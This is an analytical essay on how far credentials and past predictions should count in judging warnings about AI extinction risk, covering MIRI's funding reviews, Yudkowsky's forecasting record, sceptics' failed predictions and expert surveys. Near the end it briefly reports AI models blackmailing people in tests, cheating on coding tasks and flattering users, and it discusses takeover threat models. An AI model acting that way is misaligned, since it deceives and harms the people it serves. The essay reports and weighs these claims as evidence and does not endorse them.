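In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he wouldn't recommend the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, to donors. For a long time he had assumed that his doubts came from his inferior understanding of AI. After many conversations with the institute's supporters and with well-informed people outside it, he decided that the doubts were sound and that nobody had answered them in print.

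He began with the institute's argument. He thought that even an AI with carefully designed "Friendly" goals would very probably cause a catastrophe, since any small mistake in the theory could be fatal and nobody could test it first. He complained that the institute had ignored "tool" AI, which works out possible actions and displays them for a person to choose from, as Google Maps does with routes. He also thought the institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions. (AI companies have since built a great many agents, so it was reasonable of the institute to worry about them.)

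He also thought that claims with such enormous implications, if the institute argued them well, should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no recorded statement of either agreeing with the institute's specific views, and he suspected that they disagreed. A year earlier, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had given him a more relevant name, Moshe Looks, whom Tallinn described as Google's lead AGI developer. Tallinn quoted Looks telling other developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

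The institute's staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, so Karnofsky also looked for successful businesses, major awards or clear innovations, but he didn't see enough of them. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but compared them to essays on basketball, which can be accurate and fun to read without showing that the writer can play. The institute's output per person seemed low to him. In 2009 someone had also stolen $118,803 from the institute, about 22 per cent of that year's budget.

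He didn't mention anyone's schooling. He also explained that he was judging people because the institute's mission didn't consist of repeating activities that had worked before. A donor is paying for work that doesn't exist yet and has to guess whether these people will do it well, which matters less to someone who only wants to know whether superintelligence is dangerous.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had failed to answer in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser recalled phoning the institute's advisers when he took over. Most of them said that nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked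 the ability to run the organisation. One commenter suggested that if the institute had ignored basic books about running a nonprofit, it might have ignored the basics of AI too. That is a fair reason to check, but people who are careless about management can still do careful mathematics.

In a longer reply, Muehlhauser accepted that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said it hadn't tried very hard to get them. This weakens the case against the argument, because experts may not have rejected something nobody had asked them to assess, but it doesn't help the institute's reputation for competence. He pointed out that the leading AI textbook discussed Yudkowsky's work, and said the institute had concentrated on building a movement because it couldn't yet afford a research team. He didn't concede the point about tool AI, which he thought had dangers of its own.

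### Twelve reviewers and a grant

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and MIRI had become mainly a research group. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. All five came from a programme called agent foundations, which studies mathematically how a highly reliable reasoner would work. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove.

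Four technical advisers reviewed the work: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed it as outsiders. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

They thought that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the programme had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research they might fund. Reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone.

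The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that can check proofs about its own proof-checking. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimates that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. One internal reviewer called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, yet rated it less promising than usual as safety research. They expected AI systems to rely more on rules of thumb than on proving theorems, an objection that a referee judging only the logic would have had no reason to raise.

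The advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's chatbots, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, that judgement looks good.

An outside review of another paper, on learning from feedback that may arrive very late, shows how referees can help outsiders. The reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main result, said that the result could not be established as written, and suspected that the authors could repair it with considerable effort. The reviewer added that they could have used an existing framework. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, admitted that the proof was "a bit lax" and said that Taylor had posted clarifications. He defended the unusual set-up, which MIRI needed for a different problem,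 but conceded that the notation was stranger than necessary because "we aren't natives to this subfield".

Soares had written down his predictions beforehand, and for this paper he put the chance of a lukewarm verdict from an outside reviewer at 57 per cent, a bad one at 35 per cent and a good one at 8 per cent. He correctly expected complaints about the missing standard methods, but wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. MIRI's general view was that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

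If that is true, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence against MIRI. Suppose 80 per cent of real advances of this kind would leave reviewers unimpressed, compared with 95 per cent of failures. If the odds start even, a lukewarm review lowers the chance of a real advance only to 46 per cent, while an enthusiastic one raises it to 80 per cent. But an outsider who accepted this explanation would still need other evidence that MIRI had made progress.

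The sample of five results also had gaps. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff. No outside reviewer saw the result on logical induction, which MIRI hadn't yet written up. The sample also left out the grain of truth paper, which Soares expected to do better. Soares co-authored three of the five and Yudkowsky none, so we can learn very little from the reviews about Yudkowsky's own technical ability.

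Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, after considering about $1.5 million a year for two years. It worried that only one recently hired researcher had much hands-on experience of machine learning. But it had struggled to find people clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also wanted to recognise that MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI the right values since 2001, when few others were. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date.

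A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) says the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made other grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

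One enthusiastic reviewer is weaker evidence if you have been looking for one, because with enough reviewers somebody will probably like almost anything. Open Philanthropy seems to have allowed for this. It said that its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical, though the review had made it more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. That is a sensible reason to fund unusual research, but it is a much weaker claim than saying MIRI was right. Good Ventures records a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years.

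### Permission to try

In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that nobody should have to show a record before attempting something hard. He wrote most of it in 2014, as a dialogue set in 2010, and published it as a supplement to his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. In the dialogue, a critic named Pat Modesto finds the younger Yudkowsky writing his Harry Potter fan fiction. A masked stranger, who is Yudkowsky from 2014, describes how popular it will become. The younger Yudkowsky gives himself a 10 per cent chance of doing at least that well. Pat thinks 0.1 per cent would be generous, because Yudkowsky has never written Harry Potter fan fiction, can't name any of its awards and hasn't consulted its leading authors. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license".

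The dialogue wanders, but its argument is roughly this:

1. Whether people can do something depends on how hard it is and what they bring to it. Their present status is a poor guide. Until 1905 Einstein was a patent examiner without a doctorate.
2. A critic can make almost any ambitious project look hopeless by comparing it with a group that mostly failed, or by listing many things that must go right and multiplying the probabilities.
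3. People who will succeed fail this test as well as people who won't, so failing it is no evidence either way.
4. The critic assumes that if an outsider could make progress on an important problem, respected people would already be working on it.
5. That assumption is false when nobody loses money or status by neglecting the problem, as with AI alignment in 2010.
6. So people may attempt such problems without permission, and critics should look at the work.

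The fifth premise is strong. Open Philanthropy, which was not trying to flatter MIRI, also thought that few others had worked on the problem. The second premise is partly right, and it applies to Karnofsky's complaint about too many assumptions and Pinker's about long chains of reasoning. Yudkowsky points out that the items on such lists often depend on one another, and that a project can survive if some of them fail.

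The third premise is too strong. If 50 per cent of people who eventually succeed and 90 per cent of those who fail lack a record at the start, then lacking one is evidence that someone will fail, though far from proof. It would lower a 50 per cent chance of success to 36 per cent.

Pat also objects that people who invent bad theories of physics can't convince anyone either, and also say they know something they can't communicate. Yudkowsky replies that being unable to persuade a critic doesn't separate good projects from bad ones. He quotes a letter in which John Maynard Keynes told George Bernard Shaw that he was quite sure his next book would transform economics, but couldn't expect anyone to believe it yet. Keynes was right, but a crank could have written the same letter. This is easy to overlook because Yudkowsky chose Keynes's book and the fan fiction as examples, and he already knew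 when he wrote the dialogue that both had succeeded.

A better reply is that Yudkowsky tests himself in ways that a crank might avoid. He makes bets, and he once took a ten-question test in which he gave, for each question, a range that he was 90 per cent sure contained the answer. He missed one, the number expected of someone well calibrated. Such a person would have a 39 per cent chance of missing exactly one, compared with about 12 per cent for someone whose ranges were right only 70 per cent of the time. The test is evidence in his favour, but ten questions aren't many, and they weren't about AI. When Pat brings up people who ignore economists and wrongly predict hyperinflation, Yudkowsky says he isn't sure there is a robust way out except to learn economics.

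Cranks can therefore use the whole argument to justify trying too. This is not very alarming, because the burden of an attempt falls mostly on the person who makes it, and the argument is no reason for anyone else to believe them or give them money. Readers of fan fiction could judge the result in an evening. Yudkowsky says in the same dialogue that AI alignment is harder, since an idea has to meet many requirements at once with little room for error, and most readers can't tell whether it does. If he wants governments to halt AI research, he is asking for much more than permission to try.

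### Eighty papers

In May 2024 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly mocked Elon Musk, who was recruiting for his AI company. According to Business Today's *I very much dislike his vengeful politics* (2024), LeCun described Musk as a boss who tells his staff that their work "will kill everyone" and must be stopped. Musk asked what science LeCun had done in the past five years. LeCun replied, "Over 80 technical papers published since January 2022", and Gizmodo (2024) reports that he linked to his Google Scholar page. Musk responded that this was nothing and that LeCun was going soft.

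LeCun's figure comes to about one paper every eleven days. Gary Marcus, in *Elon Musk 1, Yann LeCun 1, Humanity*, noted that Musk had missed the chance to ask whether any of the papers mattered. A reader of the post assumed that anyone with so many papers was running a laboratory and had written none of them. Even so, the head of a busy laboratory will know a lot about current research, and the count was a good answer to Musk's question.

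LeCun's count of 80 papers would be a poor answer to Musk's warning, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2024), that AI could "kill us all". A productive researcher would publish about as many papers whether or not superintelligence is dangerous, so the number isn't direct evidence on that question. At most, it is a reason to trust LeCun more, mainly on the subjects of those papers. If any of the 80 tested whether engineers can correct a model's goals after training, naming that paper would have been a better answer. Musk's cars and rockets, which LeCun said he liked, are no better as evidence for the warning.

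The next day LeCun said that if research isn't published, "it's definitely not science". Benzinga's *Elon Musk Mocks Meta AI Chief After Yann LeCun Defines What Cannot Be Called Science* reports his fuller standard that research must be correct, reproducible and described in enough detail. Marcus objected that companies do a lot of science without publishing it, and that LeCun had confused a discovery with its publication. The fuller standard is more useful than a test of publication alone. MIRI's paper on delayed feedback didn't meet it until its authors repaired the proof, which they could do because they had written it down. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast of extinction doesn't meet the standard, since nobody can reproduce it. Neither does LeCun's forecast that engineers will keep advanced AI safe, which he has made largely in posts and interviews.

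## Past predictions as a test of the speaker

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence for judging experts. They may also be fairer than degrees to speakers from outside academia. Universities decide who graduates and referees decide who publishes, but anyone can make a dated prediction, and whether it comes true doesn't depend on who made it.

To score a speaker's predictions fairly, a critic needs predictions that were made in advance and worded clearly enough to leave little to argue about later. The critic also needs a complete list, because counting only failures would turn up 20 for someone who got 80 of 100 predictions right, but only three for someone who got two of five right. The results also need to be compared with how other people did on the same questions, because some questions are so hard that nearly everyone gets them wrong.

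Predictions are easier to test if the forecaster gives probabilities, and the usual measure is the Brier score. For each prediction, you subtract the stated probability from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it didn't, then square the result. The score is the average of these squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure of each of ten things and right about seven. Seven of the squares are 0.01 and three are 0.81, so the score is 0.25, the same as answering 50 per cent every time. Answering 70 per cent each time would have scored 0.21. A forecaster can be right most of the time and still score badly by being too sure, which is the main complaint about Yudkowsky's record.

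### Garfinkel's list

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay saying that humanity was almost certain to die and could at best do so with dignity. Some readers found this very frightening. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argued that these readers shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk any more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, still recommended reading the arguments. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. In a footnote, he said that some people are probably too dismissive of Yudkowsky because he lacks traditional credentials.

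His evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's past views:

| Period | Yudkowsky's view | Garfinkel's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Until at least 1999 | Nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and cause extinction by default | Wrong |
| 2001 | His small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power would probably set off an intelligence explosion | Very likely wrong |
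| Early 2010s | The chance of doom was around 50 per cent | Too high for the arguments available then |
| Mid-2010s | Coherence arguments strongly support the case for AI risk | Probably a large overestimate of their strength |

The nanotechnology forecast is the clearest failure, and it closely resembles his present one because both predict that a new technology will soon kill everyone. But he was only about 20 when he made it. Garfinkel admits that it might be unfair to bring up something so old, but argues that how people think at that age is some evidence of how they will think later.

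The 2008 example is more relevant because it concerns AI and Yudkowsky was by then nearly 30. In a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined "a brain in a box in a basement". A few programmers with some deep insights would write an AI that could reprogram itself and soon outstrip everyone. One of his reasons was that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, which suggests that the design of a mind is fairly simple. Garfinkel replies that a short program might still need an enormous amount of computing power. Hanson expected computing power and data to matter more than Yudkowsky did, and AI companies have since used vast amounts of both. Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to write out common-sense knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Events haven't settled the separate question of whether progress will speed up abruptly once AI systems can do AI research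 by themselves.

Coherence arguments concern agents with inconsistent preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap, a trader can keep selling them swaps until they run out of pennies. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules of consistency chooses as if maximising the expected value of some quantity, called utility. A capable AI would presumably avoid such losses, so people inferred that it would pursue some goal relentlessly. The safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that almost any behaviour maximises something. A robot that only twitches is consistent if it values twitching, so the theorem alone doesn't show that an AI will seek power.

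Garfinkel's last complaint was that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account. Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but mainly because he had been too slow to see how hard alignment was, and he hadn't discussed why his predicted dates were wrong.

### The trouble with a list of failures

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would give a more positive impression. He defended the selection by saying that Yudkowsky already had many admirers and often drew attention to his own successes. That is a fair reason to publish the failures, but a selected list of them doesn't show how often Yudkowsky's predictions were right.

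The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments on Garfinkel's post that most people with a cleaner record had never made a big claim. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He would defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, while allowing for overconfidence. Ngo is right that a list like this favours people who make few big claims. But cranks have mixed records too, so a mixed record can't by itself show that someone is a pioneer. Other readers complained that Garfinkel was counting as errors several views that were still in dispute.

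Garfinkel later wrote that he would either drop his claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it properly, because he hadn't weighed the failures against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject. He would explain that he had read old papers and mailing lists some years earlier, formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's forecasts and used the examples that came to mind. He would make it clearer that his objection on takeoff was to very high confidence in the 2000s, when the arguments had large gaps. He might remove the coherence example, since commenters had pointed out a more favourable reading of what Yudkowsky meant.

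He stood by the charge of overconfidence. When people compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, he replied that very few people that age start an organisation to prevent the extinction they predict. He also said that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, since that person may have been early because of overconfidence.

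A list drawn up today would include at least one modest success. In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano each estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8 per cent and Yudkowsky said at least 16. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky's estimate was closer, even though Christiano has much better credentials. This is only one question, and it was about the speed of progress, not whether AI will kill anyone.

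### "Frequently, confidently, egregiously wrong"

Bentham's Bulldog (2023), a blogger who had once read Yudkowsky's work "religiously", made a broader attack in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*. He wrote that Yudkowsky sounded persuasive on subjects the blogger knew nothing about but was nearly always unreasonable on the ones he knew. On AI, Bentham's Bulldog mostly relied on Garfinkel's list and on a technical critic, Jacob Cannell, and admitted that the subject was outside his own expertise. Cannell had accused Yudkowsky of misunderstanding the Landauer limit, a physical minimum on the energy needed to erase information, and Bentham's Bulldog wrote that he didn't know what that limit was.

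His own examples came from philosophy. The first was about zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to us but have no consciousness. Some philosophers argue that if zombies are possible, consciousness must be something beyond the physical facts. Yudkowsky took these philosophers to be committed to epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effects, and attacked that view. David Chalmers, the best-known defender of the argument, replied under Yudkowsky's essay that he accepts the possibility of zombies without accepting epiphenomenalism. For example, one can hold that consciousness is non-physical and still affects the body.

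So Yudkowsky had misdescribed his opponents' position. But a commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness thought Bentham's Bulldog had exaggerated how bad the mistake was. The commenter called it subtle and said many philosophers think the possibility of zombies does lead to epiphenomenalism, given some plausible assumptions. Bentham's Bulldog conceded that he had exaggerated in saying no undergraduate would make the mistake. His second example was Yudkowsky and Soares's decision theory. The commenter pointed out that a philosopher who reviewed their paper had thought it might be publishable after revision, which is very rare for people with no training in the subject. The third example was Yudkowsky's doubt that most animals are conscious, which the commenter called an extreme minority view, but one that the philosopher Peter Carruthers used to defend. The commenter still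 thought Yudkowsky "way, way overconfident" on all three.

Yudkowsky replied that philosophers who accept zombies and reject epiphenomenalism have lost track of their own thought experiment. He declined to answer the rest of the post because it opened with personal attacks.

No future event will confirm any of these views, so they can't be part of an ordinary track record. They are still some evidence of how carefully Yudkowsky reads people he disagrees with, and how sure he gets after reading them. That matters for the parts of the extinction argument that depend on philosophy. But three examples from someone who has written hundreds of essays can't show that he is *frequently* wrong.

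### The sceptics' predictions

When Pinker declined to debate Alexander in September 2026, he wrote that bets should be over "verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion". Alexander responded in October by reviewing Pinker's past statements about language models. He accused Pinker of having thought, at each new version of GPT, that AI was unlikely to get any more intelligent. His first example was a statement from 2019, around the time of GPT-2, which he reproduced as an image. The next two come from published exchanges, so readers can compare Alexander's account with what Pinker said.

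In 2022 the question was whether larger models would stop making the blunders that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had found in GPT-3, such as failing to say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Alexander says he predicted that they would and that Pinker guessed they wouldn't. Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it" in an essay published by Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. He thought that training on more text could at best compensate for lacking a world model, an internal picture of how things work. Alexander's summary is a little blunt but basically fair. If "I doubt it" meant a 25 per cent chance, Pinker's Brier score on the question would be 0.56.

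Pinker also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs except to show off, because its designers hadn't built in any way of representing intentions. He was roughly right about how people used it in early 2022, but his explanation has held up badly. People now use language models for email and legal work every day, and nobody built in the representation he thought was missing.

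Alexander was less fair about Pinker's 2023 comment on ChatGPT. He quoted it as "I doubt it will improve exponentially" and treated it as a third prediction that progress would stop. The full sentence, in the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), is "I doubt it will improve exponentially, but it will improve." The interviewer had asked about models getting "potentially exponentially better", and Pinker was disagreeing about the rate. He also expected human feedback to reduce blunders, though not to zero. He still seems to have been wrong about the rate, at least for some abilities. The evaluation group METR found that the length of software tasks models could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

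In the same interview, Pinker described asking ChatGPT whether Mabel was alive at noon if she was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. It replied that there was no information about noon. Pinker said this was because it had never been given text that made such a basic fact explicit.

Yann LeCun had already made a firmer prediction based on the same theory. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that an object on a table obviously moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explained this, so a machine trained on text would never learn it, even a "GPT-5000". When OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months later, it answered questions like this easily. LeCun had predicted that the model wouldn't learn the fact, so he was wrong even if a right answer doesn't prove understanding. He and Pinker both underestimated how much a model can learn from text that never states it.

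Today's models easily handle the trophy, table and Mabel examples. In 2026, as Alexander told Pinker, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Both sceptics therefore deserve less weight on what AI will be able to do than their honours suggest. Their failed forecasts are weaker evidence about whether a very capable AI would turn on people. Pinker could be right that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, even though he underestimated GPT-4.

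Other distinguished people did no better. Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, admitted in a comment quoted in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had known of the thesis, which he associated with Ray Kurzweil, that human-level AI would emerge once computers were fast enough, but had thought it one of the stupidest he'd ever heard. Garfinkel's list lacks this comparison. Yudkowsky was wrong in 2008 about how much computing power AI would need, but so were many people with doctorates, and unlike most of them he at least expected something dramatic.

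In November Pinker applied the same test to Alexander, pointing out that 2027 was only about six weeks away. When Alexander and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely year for the arrival of AI that outperforms people. In the passage Pinker quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030. The most likely single year can also be unlikely. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less, there is still an 80 per cent chance that 2027 is wrong. The bets that Alexander and Marcus made about AI's abilities will provide cleaner evidence when they come due in 2030. Aaronson noticed that the two men's probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric.

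### A forecast that nobody can test first

None of this tests Yudkowsky's main prediction, which nobody could confirm until it was too late. Human survival to 2040 wouldn't refute it either, because he could say that nobody had built a superintelligence yet.

Barnett and colleagues make this their main objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. They accept that demanding an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence would be unreasonable. But they argue that a theory about how training shapes a model's goals should also predict something about weaker models, and that if it doesn't, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable models friendly, and then explained each new result as compatible with what they had always believed.

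Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in an online appendix. They note that models have blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and flattered users, and say this is what you would expect if training produces alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all three behaviors are distinctly human. That is a good reply to the word "alien", but their own theory has a similar weakness. People have done almost everything, so it is hard to think of a misdeed that would count against "human drives". One reader of the essay also pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be disastrous.

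Their better point is about friendly behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it tells us little about a model's goals, because companies train models to act friendly whatever is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could say the same of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office, since a poisoner would bring cookies too. The comparison isn't perfect, because we know a great deal about why people bake and much less about why models behave as they do. But if bad behaviour counts in favour of the theory, good behaviour has to count at least slightly against it. Yudkowsky explained this rule himself in a 2007 essay, "Conservation of Expected Evidence". Where *H* is the theory and *E* is the bad behaviour,

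P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*)

Suppose you think the theory is 50 per cent likely to be true, and that a certain test has a 20 per cent chance of catching a model at blackmail. If catching it would raise your estimate to 70 per cent, then not catching it must lower your estimate to 45 per cent. Friendly behaviour can be weak evidence against the theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but it must lower your estimate at least slightly if blackmail would raise it.

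A commenter on the essay defended them on different grounds. Some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, the commenter wrote, so asking for experiments now misses the point, and "structural arguments are still valid epistemic tools". An engineer can calculate that a bridge will collapse under a certain load without driving trucks onto it, and the lack of a trial run doesn't refute the extinction argument either. But the engineer can trust the calculation because other people have tested the strength of steel. The argument about AI needs similar support for its premises, and some of them imply predictions about present models. If unwanted goals get harder to train out as models become more capable, researchers should be able to see the trend.

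The hardest premise to test this way is that engineers get only one try, because safety methods that worked on weak systems must also work on the first system strong enough to win. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between weak and strong systems is so sharp. They note that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, when people can find and fix problems. A long middle stage would help their case if the fixes kept working as the systems improved. Readers can assess both arguments without knowing about Yudkowsky's 1999 forecasts.

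### How much to discount

In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, Garfinkel, Ngo and another AI researcher all thought that Yudkowsky was overconfident and that nobody should simply adopt his probabilities, but they disagreed about what to do next. Ngo proposed correcting for the overconfidence but still giving the corrected view a lot of weight. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of a few key claims and Ngo is 10 per cent sure. If you halve Yudkowsky's figure and give it 30 per cent of the weight, you get 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20 per cent. That is about twice Ngo's own figure, and he thought a factor of two would seldom change a decision about funding.

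The other researcher replied that the exact probability can matter enormously, for example to a donor choosing between reducing AI risk and preventing pandemics. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99 per cent, preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is 50 per cent, it makes a lasting difference in half of them.

Yudkowsky's record gives such a donor good reason not to adopt his near-certainty. Ngo's approach makes more sense for someone only deciding what to read, because a person who is often overconfident can still be good at noticing important problems. Like credentials, the record matters mainly for the steps of the argument that a reader can't check.

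The blogger Bentham's Bulldog said in 2023 that he didn't really care what Yudkowsky thought, but he later reviewed the 2025 book. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a detailed reply disagreeing with parts of the review. Harms also praised the blogger for engaging in good faith and thought he had got the most important part right.

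## Credentialed scientists who share the warning

A second reply to the credential charge is that people with excellent credentials give the same warning. Both sides have cited experts in their support since at least May 2015, when Ramez Naam, a novelist who used to work at Microsoft, wrote *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* for Marginal Revolution. He pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, who had all voiced fears about AI, weren't AI researchers, and quoted people who were. One was Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and thought the frightening scenarios confused intelligence with autonomy.

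Alexander responded with a list of his own in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. To be included, a person had to work on AI and be either a full professor with highly cited papers or a respected scientist in industry. They also had to have made several strong statements supporting a near-term singularity (a runaway acceleration of technology), extreme risk from superintelligence, or both, so a researcher who expected superintelligence soon and welcomed it could have qualified. The list can't show how common these opinions were, because Alexander looked only for people who had expressed them, but a few names are enough to refute the claim that no AI researcher takes the idea seriously.

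### Etzioni's poll

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had already surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they conclude that experts thought AI would probably reach human ability by 2040–50 and very likely by 2075. About 65 per cent of one group, who had attended a conference on AGI, replied, compared with 31 per cent overall. People who go to such conferences probably expect AGI sooner than most AI researchers do, so there was good reason to survey a different group.

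In 2016 Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that, of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. The headline of his article was that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

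In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni hadn't asked the experts whether superintelligence was a threat. They noted that the same answers would have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him as unworried, although he was prominent among those who were worried. Someone can expect a danger to be decades away and still want people to work on it now, as many do with climate change.

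Dafoe and Russell then cited Bostrom's data on the question that Etzioni had left out. Bostrom and Müller had contacted the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. But only 29 replied, so "more than half" could mean 15 people. That was enough to show that some eminent researchers were worried, but not what the profession thought. A bad outcome also need not be anything like extinction.

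They accused Etzioni of an ad hominem attack on Bostrom "under the pretext of disputing his survey results". This was mostly unfair, because a critic who questions a book's data is criticising the book. But Etzioni had also quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he apologised for that in his printed response. He maintained that his poll had contributed unique data, but didn't address the complaint that he had never asked about danger.

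### One sentence and many signatures

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio headed the list of signatories. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did the two computer scientists who wrote the standard AI textbook. The organisers explain on the statement's web page that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of ridicule could see from the list that many respected colleagues took the risk seriously too.

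In 2012 Karnofsky looked for impressive people who endorsed the Singularity Institute's specific views and found none on record. The much more impressive people who signed the 2023 statement were endorsing much less, because it contains no probability, date or reason. Someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 99 per cent. A list of signatures also doesn't show how many people declined to sign. If only 2 per cent of 20,000 AI researchers were worried, there could still be 400 signatures.

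### Who answered the surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked researchers for probabilities in four surveys led by Katja Grace. Alexander reports that in the latest results, from 2024, over half of the 1,580 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. He describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation.

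In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains how she recruits respondents, mainly using the very similar 2023 survey as an example. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, offered many of them $50, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15 per cent, or 2,778 people, took part. Grace says the 2024 survey also went to tens of thousands of people, so its response rate was probably below 10 per cent.

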